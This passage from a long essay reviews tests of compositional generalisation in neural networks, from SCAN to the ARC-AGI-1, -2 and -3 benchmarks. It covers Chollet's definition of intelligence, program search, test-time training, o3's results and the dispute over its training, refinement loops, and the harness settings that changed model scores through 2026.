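| COGS | 81.1% → 83.9% | 82.1% → 83.2% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1% → 83.9% | 78.7% → 80.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped everywhere, but mostly by a few points. Its largest gain, on the length split, came mainly from making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. When Fu and Liu sampled ten answers per command from Llama, at least one was correct for 23.8% of commands after imitation alone and 24.4% after reinforcement learning.

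The best score on the length split, 23.4%, is barely above the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni got from a recurrent network with a single layer of 50 units. On "turn left", both language models did worse than the best recurrent network. The comparison slightly favours the older networks, because Lake and Baroni reported the best of 180 designs for each split. It still suggests that a larger network and extensive pretraining help very little on this task when the model learns to write out the actions directly.

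A 2022 language model had meanwhile reached 99.7% on the length split by working through intermediate steps. The difference fits the proofs that Millière and Rathkopf cite, which limit what a Transformer can compute if it has to answer immediately. A method claim about length is thus well supported for models that answer in one go and false for models that write out their work. (Whether written-out reasoning also collapses once problems become complex enough is the subject of more recent claims about reasoning models.)

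Llama's wrong answers on the length split were often nearly correct. Its answers included 98% of the required kinds of action on average, and 92% of positions followed the right pattern of repetition and change, but only 23% of answers were entirely correct. Accuracy was highest for answers of 24 to 26 actions and fell for longer ones, as it had for the recurrent networks.

Fu and Liu tested two small language models from 2024, with seven or eight billion weights each. Their experiments don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do on the same tests when allowed to reason first. The results therefore don't support the broader claim, which Fu and Liu cite from earlier studies, that even state-of-the-art language models cannot generalise compositionally.

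### Behaving systematically and representing systematically

All of these tests measure behaviour, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations. Vegner and colleagues complain that researchers who claim to answer it often overlook the difference. A network could pass SCAN by a shortcut, without having anything inside that corresponds to "jump" or "twice", or fail despite having well-structured representations because a later part of the network doesn't use them.

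The difference also affects what a success would prove. If a network passes a strict test and turns out to have structured representations, Fodor and Pylyshyn can say they predicted it. Only a network that behaves systematically without such representations would meet their challenge, and Vegner and colleagues say that would be a significant theoretical breakthrough.

Researchers have therefore begun to look inside networks, with mixed results. Some have found patterns of activity in language models that link each object in a text to its properties. Others have extracted a pattern that makes a model perform a certain task and found that it has the same effect when inserted in a different context. Both findings suggest that the models contain reusable parts.

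Vegner and colleagues describe a Transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, but the street map implied by its predictions included impossible roads, and far fewer of its routes were valid when researchers forced it to take a detour. In another experiment, researchers could read the relevant variables from a network's internal activity, but the network didn't use them on out-of-distribution problems. It succeeded only after the researchers added a component that received those variables directly.

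An and Du tried to measure the connection between structure and behaviour. They trained small Transformers from scratch on a language like SCAN's, so they knew exactly what the networks had seen. They then tested how well a simple function could calculate a network's representation of a phrase such as "jump twice" from its representations of "jump" and "twice". A large error suggests that the network does not represent the phrase as a combination of its words.

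When An and Du added meaningless words to the training commands, the error rose and accuracy on longer, out-of-distribution commands fell. The error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy across these experiments. Training the networks to keep the error low also improved accuracy (p = 0.023), which is some evidence that structure helps cause the behaviour. However, the measure is loose, because An and Du define the representation of a phrase as the average of its words' representations, and a function that receives both words could calculate that average whether or not the network had learned what "twice" means.

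## The first ARC test, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 together with a new definition of intelligence. This first version became known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, and a solver sees about three examples of that rule before having to apply it. SCAN commands, by contrast, all follow the same small grammar, and a network can train on thousands of them before the test.

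### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He argued against the common practice of judging an AI system by its skill at some task, such as chess, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so the skill is a sign of a general ability to learn, but the same inference fails for a program that can only play chess.

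His formula gives a system a score on each task, roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

It then averages the scores, with more weight on more valuable tasks. Apart from skill, each quantity is a fraction of the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough:

- **Priors:** how much of that program the system's starting state already supplies.
- **Experience:** how much relevant new information the system takes in during training.
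- **Generalisation difficulty:** how much is still missing if one has the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

Suppose two systems become equally good at a task, with a skill of 1. The first starts with 20% of the solution, gets the other 80% from examples and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The second starts with 90% of the solution and gets the rest from examples. Its generalisation difficulty is at most 0.1, because no more than 10% of the solution can be missing at the start, so it scores at most 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1.

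Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. ARC results are therefore plain percentages of puzzles solved. Chollet relied on the design of the puzzles to limit the role of prior knowledge and practice. Much of the later dispute is about systems that had a lot of prior knowledge and practice.

The definition has had a mixed reception. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough to make ARC worth studying.

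### A puzzle worked through

Each ARC puzzle has a few demonstrations, each a pair of input and output grids. Grids have up to 30 rows and columns and use ten colours. The solver gets a new input and has to produce the whole output, including its size. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts, and later competitions allowed two.

In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves toward a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version with one-row grids. It uses numbers for colours, which is how language models usually receive them: 0 is black, 2 is red and 8 is light blue.

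- **Demonstration 1:** 0 2 2 0 0 0 8 becomes 0 0 0 0 2 2 8
- **Demonstration 2:** 8 0 0 0 2 0 becomes 8 2 0 0 0 0
- **Test:** 2 0 0 0 0 8 0 becomes what?

The red shape moves right in one demonstration and left in the other, but both times it stops beside the blue cell. That suggests the rule "move the red shape toward the blue cell until they touch", which gives 0 0 0 0 2 8 0. "Move the red shape three cells toward the blue one" also fits both demonstrations, but gives 0 0 0 2 0 8 0. Most people would probably prefer the first rule, since everyday objects often move until they hit something. A careful puzzle-maker would add a demonstration with a different distance to rule out the second.

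Chollet tried to design puzzles that require only what psychologists call core knowledge: what makes something an object, how agents pursue goals, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things. He released 400 for training and 400 for public evaluation, and kept 200 private so that developers could not write solutions to them in advance.

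Three people with high IQs, working separately, solved every puzzle between them. Estimates of the average person's score depend on which puzzles were used. An early figure of about 85% came from parts of the easier training set. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a later measurement of 64% on the public evaluation set.

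### What Chollet said deep learning could not do

Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC did not appear to be approachable "by any existing machine learning technique (including Deep Learning)". This claim about the techniques of the time was accurate. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles the following year.

He also sketched a solver that would search for programs in a language with core knowledge built in, and he thought developing such a language was critical to progress in general AI. He came close to saying that machines need built-in symbols, but he offered the design only as one form a solution might take, not as a requirement in principle. He warned that ARC might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

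In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet described large language models as a "big interpolative memory". He argued that training a bigger model stores more patterns but doesn't help with a puzzle whose pattern isn't stored. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. If one did, he would want to know whether it had trained on millions of similar puzzles. He would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of one adapting on the fly to something truly new.

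Patel told Chollet that people who expected much more from scaling agreed that models would need extra computation at test time, but thought this would be fairly easy to add to a large model. "It is everything," Chollet replied. Both sides thus agreed that a model which answers at once, with its weights frozen, would not be enough, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to add what was missing.

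### Searching for a program

The first ARC competition ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and drew 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force program search. (Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which now runs the tests.) The method has three steps:

1. A programmer writes a library of operations on grids, such as "mirror the grid" or "keep only the largest object".
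2. A computer strings the operations together in many different orders and runs each sequence on the demonstration inputs.
3. It keeps any sequence that reproduces all the demonstration outputs and applies it to the test input.

A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 programs with two steps but 100 million with four, so the search soon becomes too slow for complicated rules. It also fails on any rule that needs an operation the programmer didn't think of, the same weakness that limited the early Bongard solvers. Even so, program search remained the main approach for three years.

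A language model can replace the fixed library by drafting the candidate programs, usually in Python, much as in the 2026 Bongard solver. Python can express nearly any rule, and a model trained on a lot of human code tries fewer implausible programs. Some entrants in the 2024 competition worked this way. Others had the model write many answer grids directly and then chose among them by vote.

### Training on the test puzzle

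The largest gain of 2024 came from changing a model's weights during the test. Test-time training usually goes like this:

1. Before the test, developers train a language model on a large number of ARC-like puzzles, many of them computer-generated.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, a program makes altered copies of its demonstrations by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them.
3. The model trains briefly on the copies, which adjusts its weights to this puzzle's rule.
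4. The model answers the test input, often in several altered versions, and the program picks the most common answers.

A grid has eight rotations and reflections, and there are 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine colours other than black. Three demonstrations can therefore yield many training examples.

Jack Cole, an early user of test-time training, had reached 35% with a model of only 240 million weights. In the interview with Patel, Chollet said that such a model gets 1% or 2% without training on each test puzzle. He called the method "active inference" and was enthusiastic about it. In the 2024 competition, which drew 1,430 teams, test-time training reached 53.5% on the private set.

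In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) was surprised that such methods did so well, and a little disappointed. She had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need only a few demonstrations of each rule, almost no practice on such puzzles and little computation. The winning entries trained on many extra puzzles, increased the number of demonstrations and generated many candidate answers. In terms of Chollet's formula, they gained some of their skill through more experience.

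### o3 in December 2024

The scores of OpenAI's models had barely risen for years. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list by Knoop in which GPT-4 scored 2% in 2023 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Simple program search had done several times better. Then OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of the reasoning model o1, reached 21%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced the results of its successor, a preview version of o3. The main test used 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which the organisers don't publish but have to send to a company's servers in order to test its models. OpenAI ran o3 with two amounts of computation:

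| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Semi-private score | Cost per semi-private puzzle | Public evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the $10,000 limit | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 82.8% |
| 172 times the computation | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 91.5% |

(The costs are later estimates, based on the price of o3-pro, a related model.)

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens, short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. With 1,024 attempts, o3 wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle. As Mitchell understands it, the system then submitted its most common answer. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

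Nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 worked. Chollet, who wrote the announcement, guessed that it searches through possible chains of reasoning while a second model rates how promising each one is. On this view, each chain is a program written in ordinary language, so o3 does a kind of program search. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought o3 could be just one language model writing text in the usual way. If Lambert is right, o3 differs from GPT-4o mainly in its training and in how much it writes.

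Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He did not consider o3 artificial general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also argued that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score.

### The dispute over o3's training

The announcement labelled o3 "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. Critics said it was therefore unfair to compare o3 with models that had no such preparation. OpenAI staff replied that the puzzles were a tiny part of o3's training data and that the company had done no further specialised training on them.

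OpenAI had kept to the rules. Chollet's 2019 paper assumes that a solver has access to the whole training set, and none of the training puzzles appear in the test. But the paper also says that the training data isn't strictly necessary and that practice probably wouldn't improve people's scores. If practice helped o3 a lot, o3 was not solving the puzzles the way people do. Testing a version of o3 that had not been trained on the 300 puzzles would have shown how much practice helped, but ARC Prize had not done this when it announced the scores.

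Some critics also pointed out that OpenAI could have seen the semi-private puzzles when ARC Prize tested its earlier models. There is no public evidence that it trained on them.

OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025 and said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The drop from 75.7% does not isolate the effect of training on the 300 puzzles, because the released model also had less computation available, OpenAI had adapted it for chat, and its training data probably included some ARC puzzles from the web. Still, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score, so direct training on the puzzles can't explain the whole gain.

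### A small transformer for 67 cents

The cheapest strong result comes from a developer who publishes under the name mvakde. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from random weights without any text. Training it and running it on the 400 public evaluation puzzles took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

The network trains on a small collection of ARC-style puzzles and the demonstrations from the puzzles it will be tested on, with the answers to the test inputs hidden. Each puzzle also has its own list of adjustable numbers, which the network receives along with the grid. All the puzzles share the network's weights, so the weights can capture operations common to many rules, while each list identifies its puzzle's rule. When the network gets a test input and the puzzle's list, it writes the output grid cell by cell.

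Removing the lists cut the score from 44% to 24%. The score also fell to 24% when the network received each cell's position in one long sequence instead of its position in the grid. An earlier, smaller version, described in mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had scored 27.5% for $2.

Critics complained that the network trains on the demonstrations of all the test puzzles at once, whereas a person meets puzzles one at a time. mvakde accepts that this is fair. Training on each puzzle separately cut the score from 44% to 20%, so more than half of the original score depends on learning from other puzzles. Brute-force search also scored about 20% in 2020, though on harder, private puzzles.

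The result is still strong evidence against the idea that deep learning needs huge amounts of data or a hand-made library of operations to make much progress on ARC. The grid positions and the rotated and recoloured copies did give the network some human knowledge about how these puzzles work, but much less than the "human-like reasoning" language that Chollet proposed in 2019 would have. mvakde would like to get rid of the copies.

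By Chollet's definition, such a network might count as more intelligent than a language model with a higher score, because it has so little prior knowledge and experience. Accuracy alone does not measure such differences. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

### What remains of the original claim

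*ARC-AGI-3* says that the latest base language models, as of March 2026, "still perform poorly on ARC-AGI-1". The paper uses "base model" to mean one that answers without any test-time reasoning or training. The organisers think such models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data.

Results from small networks also suggest that test-time computation matters a great deal. In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, the developer N8python reports that a transformer with 50 million weights solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles when it gave one answer to each. With test-time training it reached 47.75%, but the training does not account for the whole difference, because the model could then also give two answers per puzzle, chosen from 128 candidates.

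This record supports the method claim Chollet made in June 2024. Four years of larger models and more data raised OpenAI's scores from 0% to 5%, and scores rose quickly only when models could reason or train during the test. Chollet had described test-time methods as the missing part six months before o3, so he did not invent his exception for them after the fact.

But that claim is much narrower than the 2019 sentence, which covered all existing machine learning. The limit that remains in 2026 applies to one way of using language models, which companies no longer rely on for hard problems. The systems that later did well are still products of deep learning, so a reader who took the 2019 paper to mean that deep learning was a dead end for ARC would have been wrong within about five years.

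Chollet also underestimated how soon the missing part would arrive. He had doubted that a language model would pass 80% within a year, but o3 did so about six months later, although only at its more expensive setting. Patel's scaling advocates were closer on the timing, while Chollet was right that scaling up training alone would not be enough. After o3, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

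Defenders of the older view could say that the successful systems are really doing program search. Chollet described o3 this way, and ARC Prize describes some very small networks as having weights that "represent a task-solving program". These descriptions may be accurate, but if every successful network counts as doing program search, the claim is as hard to refute as the 2019 claim about causal and compositional components in Omniglot.

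Whether machines have met Chollet's standard depends on how much efficiency counts. On the public evaluation puzzles, o3 scored 82.8%, well above the human average of 64%, but even at its cheaper setting it cost several times as much as a person. In 2024, no one claimed the prize for an open program that solves 85% of the private puzzles within the competition's computing limits, and the 2025 competition used a harder test.

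### Whether a high score means what it should

By 2026 ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturation, and researchers were asking what the scores measured. *PotARCin* (2026), for example, asks whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse its rule in closely related puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how much they know about a subject, and that this dependence leads to new kinds of contamination.

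The organisers suspect that companies have trained models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the test. A model can write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning. The organisers' evidence includes a passage in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much this raised its score.

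Beger and colleagues looked more directly at how models solve such puzzles. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below", with 30 puzzles for each. They tested three reasoning models from 2025 and asked for both an answer grid and the rule behind it. The models received each puzzle either as numbers or as an image, and in some runs they could write and execute Python code. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in one attempt, with the models at their medium reasoning setting:

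| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

With text, o3 did slightly better than people, but all three models did far worse with images, partly because they often misjudged the size of the grid.

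The researchers then compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers had intended. In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and Gemini's answer was wrong. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the least frequent numbers and took the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

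When o3 worked from text with Python and got the answer right, about 27% of its rules were unintended or incorrect. The figure was the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The models' rules also referred more often to cells, rows and numbers, and people's to objects and shapes.

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human rate of unintended rules would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the uncertainty affects the comparison across all 480 puzzles. o3 gave a correct answer based on the intended rule for at most about 55% of them, and people did so for between 54% and 68%.

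Classifying rules also takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on a sample of the rules. A written rule does not prove how a model reached its answer, although the rules matched the answer grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

People also saw colours where the models saw numbers, so they could not use the order of the numbers as a clue. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they worked from text. They object to treating a high score on the text version as proof of humanlike abstraction, and the results support this objection.

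Accuracy can also understate a model's ability, because the models often found the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

Shortcuts may be harder to find in ARC than in ConceptARC, whose puzzles are simpler. But in preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, Beger and colleagues also found signs that models had overfitted to the standard numbering of the colours.

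## The second and third ARC tests, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, three months after o3's results, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. A year later it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games. The best model now scores above 95% on both, although scores on the games depend heavily on the software that connects a model to them.

### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

Like the first test, ARC-AGI-2 uses coloured grids and gives a few demonstrations per puzzle, but its rules have more parts. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that a shape stands for an instruction. In an invented example, the colour of a small mark in the corner might determine how to recolour everything else. *ARC-AGI-3*, the 2026 paper that introduced the third test, reports that people take about 300 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for one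 from the first test.

More than 400 people with no training on such puzzles took part in the human testing. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, between two and ten of them tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The organisers therefore call the whole test solvable by people. But a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could still be included, so a typical person may score well below 100%.

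### Proposing, checking and revising

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium reasoning setting. At the high setting it returned answers to only 15 of the 120 puzzles. In *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize judged that too few to be representative.

By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at a cost of $0.81 per puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. The AI company Poetiq then raised Gemini's score to 54%, at about $31 per puzzle, by running the model inside a refinement loop. ARC Prize called refinement loops the central theme of the year's progress. A typical one works like this:

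1. The model proposes a program that might turn each input grid into its output. The program can be in Python or in ordinary English.
2. The system applies the program to the demonstrations and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. The model sees the errors and revises the program.
4. The system repeats these steps until a program reproduces every demonstration, then applies that program to the test input.

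In the earlier puzzle, a red shape moves toward a blue one. A first program might move the red shape three cells to the right, which reproduces the first demonstration but fails the second, where the blue shape is on the left. Correcting that error might produce a program that moves the red shape three cells toward the blue one. This version passes both demonstrations, so the loop stops, even though most people would have chosen the rule "move the red shape until it touches the blue one". Checking a program against the demonstrations can catch a wrong rule only if that rule fails at least one of them.

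Poetiq's loop added 23 points to Gemini's score and multiplied the cost by 38. More than half of the rise from 3% to 54% came from the models themselves, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% without the loop. ARC Prize argues that these models also refine their answers internally as they reason. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. The extra text gives the model room to try and check ideas, but calling it a program uses the word as loosely as Chollet did in his account of o3.

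Refinement also helped some very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights, starts with a guess at the output grid and improves it up to 16 times. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice o3's score.

In 2026 individual models scored well above Poetiq's system. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. ARC Prize had expected the best general refinement methods to be built into the companies' own systems. That may have happened, but outsiders can't separate the effect of refinement from that of better training. The organisers also suspected companies of training on ARC-like puzzles, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format.

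### The offline contest

ARC Prize's yearly contest on Kaggle is a stricter test of efficiency. Entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so they can't query a commercial model, and winners must publish their code. The target was 85% on the private puzzles.

In 2025 the contest drew 1,455 teams, and a team from NVIDIA won with a score of 24%. Its system combined computer-generated training puzzles with test-time training, using a model with four billion weights. The system cost about $0.20 per puzzle, a tenth as much as Claude Opus 4.5.

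The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2, so ARC Prize promised in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* to award the grand prize to the top entry even if it scored below 85%. Four teams reportedly passed that score. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to both Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results the organisers released on 4 December, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

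*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry that shows how such systems had changed. Frieder started with an open language model of 176 billion weights, which was far too large for the contest's hardware, so he removed parts of it and stored many of the remaining weights in three bits each. Several copies of the model then wrote and tested programs independently, and another step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, using four graphics cards for twelve hours. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

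Small systems improved too. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The 2025 winner scored lower with a network about 50 times as large.

Purely symbolic search did less well but was extremely cheap. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 winner, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. The 2026 winners' scores are consistent with that view if programs written by a language model count as symbolic, but they don't support the idea that people have to supply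 the symbols.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 drops the demonstrations. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

In one of the public games, the player puts coloured pieces into matching sockets. Later levels add purple bands that block ordinary movement and pistons that extend at regular intervals as the player acts. A player who experiments can discover that a piston will carry a piece through a band. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

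The designers allowed only core knowledge, as in the earlier tests, and excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To prevent wins by luck, they rejected levels that a player making random moves would win more than once in 10,000 tries, though some introductory levels were exempt. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models and another 55 fully private ones for the contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, because the organisers thought the public and private puzzles in the first two tests had been too alike.

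The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each completed level it is:

level score = (human baseline / player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. In practice the organisers stop a model after five times the baseline, where it would score only 4%. Later levels count for more, and a system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, though its score for a game can't exceed 100%. The formula counts only actions in the game, so the amount of thinking a system does between them doesn't affect its score.

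To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public, with ten people playing each candidate game for the first time. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

People who gave up therefore don't affect the baseline, and a score of 100% is better than the typical tester's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. As with Bongard problems, a model can score far below one human baseline and close to another.

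### The first scores and the case for a plain interface

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Simpler programs had scored higher the previous summer in a preview contest that used a few early games. The winner scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and explored as widely as it could.

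ARC Prize then reviewed 160 runs by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lists the three errors. The models noticed what an action did in one place but didn't work out the general rule. They mistook the game for a familiar one. They sometimes completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

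These scores came from a deliberately plain harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and tools. In this one, the model received the grid, a short prompt telling it to win, and the text of its own earlier replies. It had no tools for running code.

The organisers gave several reasons for this in their launch paper. They wanted the official scores to show how close models were to general intelligence, which they understood as a system's ability to handle problems nobody had prepared it for. A harness built for ARC-AGI-3 would contain some of its designer's intelligence. The human testers had also arrived without tools or advice. And using one interface for every model made the comparison between companies fair.

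The organisers also had evidence that special harnesses don't generalise. A team from Duke University had built one while looking at three of the games. On a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On yet another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The organisers concluded that the plain format wasn't holding the models back.

### Two settings that tripled a score

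In July GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a *Pokémon* game. They looked at its attempts and traced much of the model's confusion to two features of the official harness.

Like other reasoning models, GPT-5.6 Sol generates private reasoning text before it replies. The harness deleted that text after every action, so the model still had its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. When the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

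OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that the settings should match how people use the model.

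Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. But he considered general settings "fair game" if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates unequal test conditions, but he would tolerate this if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

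OpenAI had the better argument about memory. The Duke experiment shows that strategies designed around a few games may not transfer to others, but OpenAI's settings contain no strategy for any game. OpenAI's result also undercuts the organisers' conclusion that the format wasn't a limiting factor. With the plain harness, models lacked the human testers' ability to remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

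The memory problem doesn't fully explain the low score. Even with both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's own estimate for the average human tester. The Decoder's headline unfairly compared its 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, while Claude's official figure comes from the harder semi-private ones.

Custom harnesses raised the public score much further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness where the model must predict the result of each batch of actions. Lehmann and colleagues reached 100% with the same model. It has now scored 13.3%, 38.3%, 85.1% and 100% on the same 25 games. The last two results are weaker evidence about performance on new games, because harness designers can study the public games as they work.

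### How a custom harness plays

Lehmann and colleagues' harness, Tycho, resembles the refinement loops for ARC-AGI-2. The model can write a Python program that simulates the game, check it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to search for a plan before acting in the real game.

In the game with the sockets, GPT-5.6 Sol at first assumed that every piston extends downward. On the sixth level, its program searched all 6,888 positions reachable under this assumption and found no way to win. The model then guessed that a piston extends away from whatever surface holds it. The first move of its new plan also tested this guess, and the pistons changed appearance as predicted. The model finished the level in 45 actions, against a human baseline of 132.

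Even with an accurate simulation, a player needs to know the goal. In another game, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that correctly reproduced the moves it had seen, but the model misread a picture on the screen that hinted at the objective. It made detailed plans to reach one wrong goal after another and used 314 actions without completing a level.

By November the leading models hardly needed the simulations on the public games. Lehmann and colleagues ran four models three times each under four policies, including one in which the model reasoned directly without writing a simulation. Every combination of model and policy averaged at least 98.68%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with direct reasoning, but it won in fewer actions when it wrote simulations (6,277 under the most thorough policy, compared with 7,014). So an explicit program helps with planning, but this model can learn the games without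 one.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026 and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize had tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the model developer's own general features for managing memory, which for OpenAI are the two settings from July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

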